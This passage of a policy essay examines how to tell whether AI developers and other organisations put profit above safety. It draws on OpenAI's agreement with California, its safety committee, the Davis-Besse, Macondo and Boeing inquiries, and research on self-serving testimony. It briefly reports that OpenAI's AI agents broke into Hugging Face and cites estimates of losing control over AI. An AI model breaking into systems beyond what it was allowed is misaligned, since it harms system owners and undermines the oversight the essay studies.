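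Anthropic publishes a report all the same, and plans to do so annually. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith". Her examples include health workers who used Anthropic's model Claude against Ebola and security staff who used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These are real public benefits, but they came from people using the company's product, so they served its business as well as its mission. They are evidence of the company's effect on the public, but evidence of its motive would have to come from models that it delayed or gave up at a cost.

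### Keeping conflicted people out

The law can avoid the question of motive by banning anyone with a stake in a decision from making it. In Keech v. Sandford (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and its profits to the child, even though the child could not otherwise have had it. He feared that trustees would stop trying to renew leases for children if they could take the leases themselves. Similarly, US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in government decisions that affect their own finances.

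Such bans have two advantages. A court can check what someone owned far more easily than why they acted. A ban also works against bias that the decision-maker does not notice, a kind of bias that Verstein's model leaves out. Under a ban, an executive whose shares would rise after a launch could not take part in the decision to launch, however honestly she judged the risks.

Bans also stop honest decisions and exclude people who know the subject. John Langbein, a Yale law professor, made this case against strict trust rules in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). He argued that the rules date from a time when courts were poor at finding facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done. Courts now have better records and procedures, so he would let a conflicted trustee defend a decision by proving that it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. His argument is strong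 where a court can obtain the files but weaker for AI developers. Outsiders seldom see any internal record of a release decision, so the old worry about concealment still applies.

A complete ban on shareholders making decisions about an unreleased AI model would be impractical. Most people who understand the model work for its developer and own its shares, so the ban would leave the decision to people who depend on them for information. It also would not remove other motives, such as ambition or the wish to beat a rival. A narrower ban, covering only those who can overrule the safety staff, would exclude fewer experts.

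The table applies the four duties to the invented launch, in which waiting a month for more tests would cost $200 million.

| Duty | What a court has to find out | Is it a breach to launch partly for the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole-interest rule | Whether the decision-makers gave weight to any other interest | Yes, even if they would have launched anyway |
| Proper-purpose rule | What the power is for, and which purpose was the main one or made the difference | Only if money was an improper purpose and was the main one or made the difference |
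| PBC balancing | Whether directors were informed, disinterested and within reason | No, if they also considered the public benefit |
| Ban on conflicted decision-makers | Who stood to gain | The reason doesn't matter, only whether anyone with a stake took part |

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and in return Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to its restructuring. Paragraph 8 requires the company's founding certificate to say that the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. It expressly rules out shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same commitment. One of its stated aims was that the safety mission should not "be diluted by the pecuniary interests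 of the PBC".

This is a sole-interest rule inside a company whose directors otherwise have to balance several interests. The ban on considering "any other interest" covers a director's wish to beat a rival and the finances of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a stockholder. By September 2026 the foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered their value by 1% would cost it nearly $2 billion. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed.

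A determined director could get around the rule the same way as the pension manager who calls climate change a financial risk. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so she could argue, perhaps sincerely, that revenue pays for beneficial research or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Pension managers have to explain how a factor affects returns, and others can check that explanation against figures. Her argument would be harder to check because the benefit to all of humanity is harder to measure.

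Fortune (2026) quotes a related objection from Ebrahim, that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The short mission statement does omit safety, but his objection is slightly overstated because the company has also committed itself to the OpenAI Charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 give the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the means to enforce the rule. The committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra safeguards and halt a release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings and must receive the information directors regularly get.

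The memorandum contains only a narrow ban on conflicted decision-makers. The chair and one other director must serve only on the foundation's board, but everyone else may also serve on the company's board. Those who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

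The foundation has the power to appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal for it to pass.

### What counts as a safety issue

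Paragraph 8 applies only to safety and security issues, which the memorandum doesn't define. Suppose the invented company were under this rule. If managers ask the board whether the biological weapons tests are good enough, the directors may not mention the $200 million. If managers say the tests are good enough and ask when to launch, the directors may treat the date as a business question and weigh the cost of waiting against everything else. Both questions concern the same month of testing, and the managers choose which one to ask.

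Paragraph 8 limits this problem by applying the rule to all actions and decisions that committee members take in that role. Once the committee takes up a matter, its members may consider only the mission, so the committee can widen the rule's reach by taking up more matters. How far it can go depends on the contract that contains the approval right and on a resolution that the foundation's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public is not.

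Some decisions are hard to classify. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company could save money by opposing a safety law. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked in its second assessment whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired wrote to the committee because they thought their dismissal bore directly on its work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the freedom to consult outside experts without fear "is itself an essential safety mechanism". Dismissals can be just as hard to classify, because the directors may consider the company's commercial interests if they see them as a personnel matter but not if they see them as a safety issue.

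Even a committee that always follows the rule can apply it only to the decisions it sees, so a tester should ask for a list of decisions that managers treated as ordinary business although someone on the safety staff had objected.

### How the committee has worked

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about some of its work in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

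This is better evidence than an unused power, which is all that many oversight bodies can show, but it is still thin. Kolter's account does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost. If a delay cost nothing, the company had no reason to resist. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for things they were willing to give. Kolter also spoke of requesting a delay, whereas paragraph 11 lets the committee require one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the managers refused.

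The best-known delay came later, in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company attributed the delay to concerns its researchers had raised. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a flagship model probably hurt OpenAI commercially, so this is closer to a case where safety and profit conflict than anything in Kolter's testimony. But OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have done the company far more harm than a delay.

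Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, also joined the committee. This met the requirement for a second director who serves only the foundation, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

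Christiano was a risky choice for a company that wanted a quiet committee, although the criticism is fair about the numbers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the committee's work does not yet meet.

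The table sets some of OpenAI's commitments against what outsiders know about them, mostly from Not For Private Gain's 2026 assessment.

| Commitment | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| A contract gives the committee an approval right (paragraph 9) | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee can halt releases (11) | Two formal requests for delay, without details |
| A second director serves only the foundation (14) | Christiano, since September 2026 |
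| Most of the company's directors are independent (15) | Altman is the only employee, but six of the foundation's ten directors before Christiano had business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least annually (17) | None by September 2026 |
| Senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and foundation directors twice a year (18) | Nothing about the meetings is public |

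The coalition's most practical complaint is that it found no public sign of anyone employed to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those whose roles it announced work mainly on grants and general operations. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as a failure to meet a specific duty to staff the committee, but the memorandum is less specific. It requires the company to supply whatever staff and resources the foundation reasonably requires for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff, it may be because it never asked for any, much as St. David's never asked for its missing reports on charity care.

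The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on the company's safety teams for information. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. *OpenAI Report Card* repeats the newspaper's claim but omits the denial. Even if OpenAI is right, the committee would rely on people whose managers want to launch.

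OpenAI has answered other criticisms only in part. It said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but did not say whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The coalition sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the foundation's supervisory role. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the foundation employed safety researchers, so his remark may not show that. Other critics went to the attorney general. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than 50 labour, charitable and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the trial.

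The first annual report on the mission could settle some of these questions. The memorandum gives no exact date for it, but a year had passed by late October 2026. The coalition found no report in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The coalition wants the report to cover how OpenAI defines a safety issue, when the committee used its powers, what staff the committee has, and how directors who sit on both boards handle their loyalties to each.

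An annual report would still be the company's own summary, written months after the decisions. A better measure, which the coalition suggested in 2025, is for the attorneys general to require the committee to document its reasons when it makes each important decision. Directors breach a sole-interest rule by weighing any other interest, so a record of their discussion is the most direct evidence of whether they followed it. Directors who knew that the attorney general would read the record might leave financial considerations out of the minutes and discuss them elsewhere, so he would also need the briefing papers and messages they received before the meeting.

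## Safety and production in accident inquiries

After a disaster or near miss, investigators can often read emails, budgets and test results from before anyone expected an inquiry. In three well-documented American cases, at a nuclear plant, an oil well and an aircraft maker, investigators used such records to examine whether cost or schedule had displaced the organisation's stated safety priority.

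### Davis-Besse

In late 2000 and early 2001, operators of several US nuclear plants found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack all the way round a nozzle could eject it and let the cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, asked the 12 most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or show why they could safely wait. By mid-November, only Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had not agreed on an inspection date with the NRC. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for 30 March 2002.

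NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, writing that public safety "cannot be assured" without the inspection. FirstEnergy told them what an extra shutdown would cost, then offered to close on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and take other precautions. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

The February inspection found cracks no worse than the staff had predicted. In March, workers unexpectedly found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid. Only about three-eighths of an inch of steel lining still held in the coolant. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, ranks the cavity as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

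The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay and reported that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy (reproduced in Arora's *Davis-Besse*, 2013). In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), Meserve replied for all five commissioners that Bell was wrong. He wrote that the NRC considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety, and that its experts had agreed unanimously that the plant could run until February.

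The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Meserve was describing the strictest kind of safety-first claim, under which cost may decide the date once the risk is below a threshold. George Mulley, a senior member of Bell's investigative staff, told ENR, a construction magazine, that "we didn't say that the staff sacrificed public health and safety". Both accounts could be right unless cost also influenced the judgment that the risk was acceptable.

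The best evidence on that point is how the experts became unanimous. At a staff meeting on 28 November, a manager first asked whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. The manager then asked only whether they expected a nozzle ejection or another serious event before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The second question was an easier test for the delay to pass, because the NRC can act whenever it lacks reasonable assurance of safety, even if an accident is unlikely. The staff also acknowledged that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

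Nobody recorded the discussion or who attended, and the NRC wrote down its full reasons only a year later, so an outsider cannot tell why the manager changed the question. Money probably affected the date, because FirstEnergy would have had much less reason to ask for a delay if shutting down had cost nothing. But there were other reasons to wait, including a shortage of inspection equipment and the extra radiation that inspectors would receive.

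Bell's wording also treats two motives as one. He wrote that FirstEnergy "sought" the delay and the staff "allowed" it because of money, although a company can ask for commercial reasons and a regulator can agree for technical ones. He made a stronger claim in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* (2003), where he attributed a financial motive to the NRC's decision itself.

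Meserve said that judging the delay by a cavity the staff knew nothing about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking." He was right about that, but the second vote and the missing records would be just as troubling if the lid had been sound. The staff had also relied on FirstEnergy for much of their information. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

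### Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. By then the well was at least 38 days behind schedule and had cost BP more than $142 million, compared with a planned $96 million. Running the rig cost about $1.5 million a day.

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate the Gulf oil spill. At a hearing in November 2010, its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said the investigators had so far found nobody who had made "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety", as quoted in Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation* (2010). Snow's *Macondo actions did not sacrifice safety to save money, panel told* has him specifying people "onshore or at the well itself". Both versions may be accurate, since Bartlit had said he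 would repeat the point.

That afternoon he narrowed his claim. The Hill's *Markey hits spill commission finding on BP cost-cutting* quotes him as saying that at $1.5 million a day "money enters in", and that he meant only that nobody had sold out safety "on the rig that night". The narrower claim does not cover BP's office staff, who had made most of the disputed decisions.

The final report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, published in January 2011, was more critical. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk although a safer alternative was available. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that they could not say whether anyone "consciously chose a riskier alternative" because it was cheaper. Bartlit's team went a little further in its own report for the commission,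 calling it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had influenced decisions, "conscious or unconscious".

In September 2014, after a trial without a jury, Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent. According to Courthouse News, he described BP's decisions as "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money". He called three of them profit-driven. The table compares his conclusions with the commission's on some of the main decisions.

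| Decision | Did it save time, according to the commission? | Who made it | Barbier's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralisers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement surrounds it evenly | Yes | BP onshore | Added risk |
| Pumping cement without a successful stability test | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, onshore | Negligent, but not how the well failed |
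| Not running instruments down the well to check the cement | Yes | BP onshore | Negligent and profit-driven |
| Pumping leftover materials into the well to avoid having to dispose of them | Yes | BP onshore | Negligent and profit-driven |
| Accepting a pressure test that the well had failed | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig | Reckless |
| Drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin | Not on its list | BP | Negligent and profit-driven |

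Bartlit and Barbier drew on much the same facts but were answering different questions. Bartlit was looking for someone who had compared safety with money and knowingly chosen money. A person who thinks about the ten hours a task will take, and never about the risk of skipping it, makes no such comparison. In Verstein's model, that person has a strong profit motive and a safety reason, S, close to zero. Barbier could call the resulting decision profit-driven, while Bartlit could truthfully say that nobody had consciously traded safety for money.

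Barbier's legal standard didn't require a conscious trade of safety for profit either. Under it, someone is reckless if he knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to a grave danger, even if he fails to see the danger himself. The BP supervisor on the rig knew that the pressure readings conflicted, and a BP engineer in Houston told him in effect that the pressure test could not count as a success. Neither man ordered another test. This was enough for gross negligence whatever their motive, so the case against BP didn't depend on the finding about profit, though that finding strengthened it.

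The emails about centralisers show why the evidence on motive was ambiguous. BP's team leader on shore argued against fitting more of them, partly because "it will take ten hrs to install them", but also because they might get stuck on the way down. A colleague who thought the cement job would probably be fine agreed with him about "the risk/reward equation", and by risk he meant the pipe getting stuck. Saving time was one motive alongside a real engineering worry. The decision fails an any-motive standard, but the emails don't show whether the engineering worry alone would have led to the same decision.

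BP rejected the ruling and said it would appeal (Sayre, 2014). That November, Barbier refused to amend his findings or hold a new trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015), and BP later settled. Barbier's finding has more weight than Bartlit's remark because it followed a full trial, whereas Bartlit spoke partway through an inquiry that had no subpoena power. Bartlit also had a decent reason to be cautious, since some of the people he might have blamed were dead and could not answer.

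### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic majority staff concluded in September 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and play down MCAS.

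The strongest evidence predates the crashes. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. Minutes from 2013 record staff worrying that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead regulators to demand more testing and training. The minutes show that employees connected how they described the software with the commercial consequences. Boeing replied that it had made mistakes, learned from them and strengthened its safety practices.

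Congress also ordered a broader review. Koenig (2024) reported that the expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. The panel told the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that it had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, run seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel's most useful findings concern Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Their refusal to approve something can cost Boeing money, so they need protection from their managers. Boeing had reorganised their unit to make retaliation harder. But according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the panel found that managers could still punish them through salaries and furlough rankings. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations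 in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), and 44 of them were for Boeing alone.

The National Commission took safety culture to include the values, attitudes, skills and habits that determine an organisation's commitment to safety. A safety-culture assessment can show that staff are afraid to object, which makes commercial pressure more likely to go unchallenged, but it can't establish why managers took a particular decision.

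Another weakness of surveys is that people can sincerely value safety and still agree to a risky delay. The semiannual report that contained Bell's summary on Davis-Besse also described a survey of the NRC's workforce. It concluded that the agency's safety culture seemed to be improving and that staff saw themselves as dedicated to the safety mission. They may well have been, and Bell could still be right about Davis-Besse. Answers about what happened to the last person who objected would depend less on respondents' good intentions.

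Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware. Under the *Caremark* rule, directors are liable if they make no honest effort to set up monitoring of a central risk, or knowingly ignore warnings from that monitoring. The shareholders used their right to inspect company records and found that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing.

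Under the *Caremark* rule, the shareholders had to show only that the directors had not honestly tried to oversee safety. They did not have to show that any director preferred profit to safety, which is the hardest part of proving motive. Missing minutes had left the Davis-Besse inquiry inconclusive, but here they helped the shareholders, because the court could infer that discussions missing from the minutes had never taken place.

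### Whose motive an organisation has

The Justice Department and the House committee disagreed about who was to blame at Boeing. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The committee had also looked at budgets, schedules and contracts, and it blamed the whole programme. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

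Employment law has a rule for cases where one person's motive influences an organisation's decision through somebody else. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported that he had broken its terms. The head of personnel, who did not share their hostility, read his file and dismissed him.

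In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for its supervisors' hostility toward a worker even though someone else made the final decision to dismiss him. The worker must show that a supervisor acted out of hostility the law forbids and meant to cause the dismissal or a similar penalty, and that the act was a fairly direct cause of it. An independent review by the final decision-maker protects the employer only if it finds reasons that justify the dismissal without relying on the biased supervisor's account.

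Suppose a product manager at the invented company wants to launch before the rival, so he deletes the worst biological weapons result from the summary the chief executive reads. She honestly concludes that the model is safe. Someone who examined only her motive would clear the company, but under Staub's reasoning the product manager's motive counts as the company's too. If she had asked the testers for the full results and had good reason to launch anyway, the company would have a defence.

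Staub's rule doesn't cover Macondo, because nobody there seems to have intended an unsafe result. It wouldn't cover FirstEnergy's influence on the NRC either, because the company was not the regulator's subordinate. A tester may still want to trace such influence, but would need grounds outside employment law to attribute it to the organisation.

Whether courts attribute employees' recklessness to their company can also depend on the penalty. BP argued that it should not pay extra for recklessness that its management had neither authorised nor approved. Barbier rejected this argument for pollution penalties and held the company responsible for its employees' conduct. For punitive damages, a higher court's precedent led him to accept it, so finding BP reckless was not enough.

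### Small choices that add up

An organisation can also favour profit without anyone deciding that it should. BP recorded how long each task on the rig took and compared it with the fastest time on record. It tracked the cost of about 10,000 items, down to a $15 cargo box. Its risk register for the well covered effects on time and cost but not on safety. Staff appraisals put safety first but measured it mainly by injuries, which are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout. An engineer could therefore see how much time and money a shortcut saved but had no comparable figure for the danger it added.

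Suppose engineers take 20 shortcuts on each well, and each saves ten hours and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout. At $1.5 million a day, each shortcut saves $625,000, and the risk looks negligible to whoever takes it. But if the risks are independent, together they add about a 2% chance of a blowout per well, or about one blowout for every 50 wells. Over 50 wells the company would save $625 million, while the Macondo blowout cost BP more than $60 billion. Choosing the saving every time would therefore lose money overall, so a pattern of such choices is poor evidence that anyone deliberately put profit first.

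The motive is easier to find in higher-level decisions about what to measure. Somebody designed a risk register that left out safety, and BP decided to stop detailed outside reviews of a well once drilling began. A tester can ask why, and whether anyone objected. If a manager had rejected a proposal to continue the reviews because they would slow the rig, that would be a conflict case with an identifiable decision-maker.

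William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, also stressed the pattern, saying in KUNC's *Panel spreads blame for BP oil rig explosion* (2011) that it made the commission see "a large problem". A pattern is persuasive because an innocent explanation for one shortcut rarely covers all of them. But the commission's list is weaker evidence than "seven out of nine" suggests. Its title describes the entries as examples of decisions that increased risk "while potentially saving time", so the investigators had selected them partly for their potential to save time. To show a bias towards speed, they would also have had to count how often the same team spent time to reduce a risk.

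A related problem is that accident inquiries leave out identical choices that ended well. The commission noted that many companies don't check their cement with instruments until a later phase of work, and most of their wells do not blow out. Investigators who see only the disaster may mistake normal practice for unusual greed, and knowing the outcome also biases their judgment. A defender of BP can fairly ask how many successful wells would look just as bad under the same scrutiny.

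Showing that a shortcut was common in the industry doesn't clear a company, since a whole industry can take the same shortcuts for the same commercial reasons. A more direct test is to compare decisions on wells that were over budget with decisions on wells that weren't. Suppose half of 100 wells were over budget. If engineers skipped the cement check on 45 of those wells and only 10 of the others, cost is a plausible explanation, whether or not any well blew out. If they skipped it equally often in both groups, being over budget doesn't explain the skipped checks. The wells in both groups would have to be similarly difficult, because difficult wells tend to run over budget, as Macondo did.

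Near misses supply some of the missing cases. In December 2009, four months before the blowout, gas entered the pipe above another Transocean well, in the North Sea, after the well had passed a similar pressure test. The crew closed the well in time but lost more than 11 days' work. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but says they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Something still went wrong in each near miss, so a tester also needs decisions from ordinary days, chosen without looking at how they turned out.

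## Self-serving testimony

Emails and minutes rarely cover everything, so investigators also ask the people who made a decision why they made it. Those people usually have a stake in the answer, and they may not know the real reason themselves.

Suppose the invented company's chief executive launches on 1 March and later testifies that the remaining tests were unnecessary. If she launched for the $200 million, she may be lying. She may also have deceived herself, because wanting the money made the tests seem less useful. Or she may be making an honest mistake that has nothing to do with wanting the money. For example, she may remember being convinced by a reassuring report that she actually read after she had decided.

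Lawyers use cross-examination mainly to catch lies. They look for contradictions, invented details and earlier statements that don't match. An executive who believes her own account doesn't have to keep track of a second story, so she can stay calm and consistent even when her account is wrong.

### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their explanations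 are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

Another of their experiments is closer to a dispute about motive. Half the students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved warmly, and half watched one in which he behaved coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, looks and mannerisms, and said that these had made them dislike him. In fact, his coldness had made them dislike these traits. A manager who resents a worker's complaint could make the same mistake and sincerely testify that he turned against her because of her lateness.

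Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics still dispute what the results mean, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who cite the stocking experiment against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Unlike the position of a stocking, money is an obvious and plausible reason for a business decision. On Nisbett and Wilson's own theory, executives should often be able to report it, though they may not want to.

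*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found that people will defend choices they did not make. The researchers showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches immediately, and no more than 26% by any measure. Participants explained the switched choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

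Later experiments found the same effect at different strengths. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) switched samples of jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face experiment in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9% of the switches immediately. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5%.

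These figures may include people who noticed the switch and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 41 people and colour photographs. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick, participants picked out 83% of the switches they had let pass, and their pupils had widened when those switches happened. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The evidence was weaker for faces, where participants picked out only 29% of the switches they had let pass.

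If Grassi and colleagues are right, some of what looked like self-deception was people going along with a situation. Employees who have to explain their boss's decision may do the same, and asking them directly whether they agreed with it could reveal that.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know their reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size or the quality of the plot, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers calculated each feature's actual weight from the choices. The reported and calculated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other people who saw the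 same choices and were paid for accuracy were clearly worse at guessing the weights, so the choosers weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

That is a serious correction to Nisbett and Wilson, but it gives a court only limited reassurance. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and none of them stood to lose a job or a lawsuit over their answers.

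### Motives that need an excuse

Melvin Snyder and colleagues (1979) invited students to watch a film in one of two areas, each with a television and a stranger, one of whom wore a leg brace. When both televisions showed the same film, 58% of the students sat with the disabled person, compared with 17% when the films differed. The researchers varied which film played where, so taste in films can't explain the drop. Students who wanted to avoid the disabled person apparently did so only when they could say they preferred the other film.

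In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) turned this idea into a general method. In their model, a person's value for an option is the value the person openly gives it plus a hidden preference, which has more influence when the options also differ in other ways. Suppose a manager openly rates women one point above equally qualified men but has a hidden preference for men, worth 0.4 points when two candidates have the same degree and 1.6 points when their degrees differ. He hires the woman when the degrees are the same and the man when they differ, whichever degree the man has. No consistent view about degrees and gender explains both patterns.

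A tester could look for the same pattern at an AI developer. Suppose a developer repeatedly has to choose which one of two equally risky models to release. When both have the same kind of safety evidence, it releases the one with lower expected revenue. When one has laboratory tests and the other has outside reviews, it always releases the one with higher expected revenue and praises whichever kind of evidence that model has. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the developer chooses by revenue whenever it can cite another reason.

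Cunningham and de Quidt acknowledge that the pattern could come from someone who follows a rule against open bias, someone protecting a reputation, or someone unaware of the preference. The method can therefore reveal a hidden motive without showing whether the person is lying.

Hidden motives of this kind may also be fairly rare. Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, had 240 people act as employers and paid them for hiring whichever candidate had done better on a logic task. About 26% openly favoured men over equally qualified women, and 13% openly favoured women. Between 4% and 8% of all the employers discriminated against women only when the candidates' qualifications differed, which hid the motive. This group was not visible in the overall figures, because employers chose the man 57% of the time when qualifications were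 equal and 58% when they differed. The researchers could find it only by comparing several decisions by the same person.

People can also change their criteria to suit the result they want. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked students to choose a police chief from a man and a woman, one streetwise and the other well educated. Students rated education as more important when the man had it, so they could favour him and believe they were judging on merit. When students committed to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. *How can we detect hidden forms of gender discrimination?* (Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues) recommends that employers do the same. A safety framework is this kind of commitment, as long as the developer doesn't revise it after learning which model it would delay.

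### How a stake changes judgment

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the injured rider and the other played the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement before delays became expensive. Each also privately predicted what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When they learned their roles before reading the evidence, the riders' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

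Both groups had the same role and the same money at stake when they made their predictions. The stake distorted people's judgment mostly while they were reading, by affecting what they noticed and believed. An executive who knows what a delay would cost before she reads the test results is in the same position as the first group.

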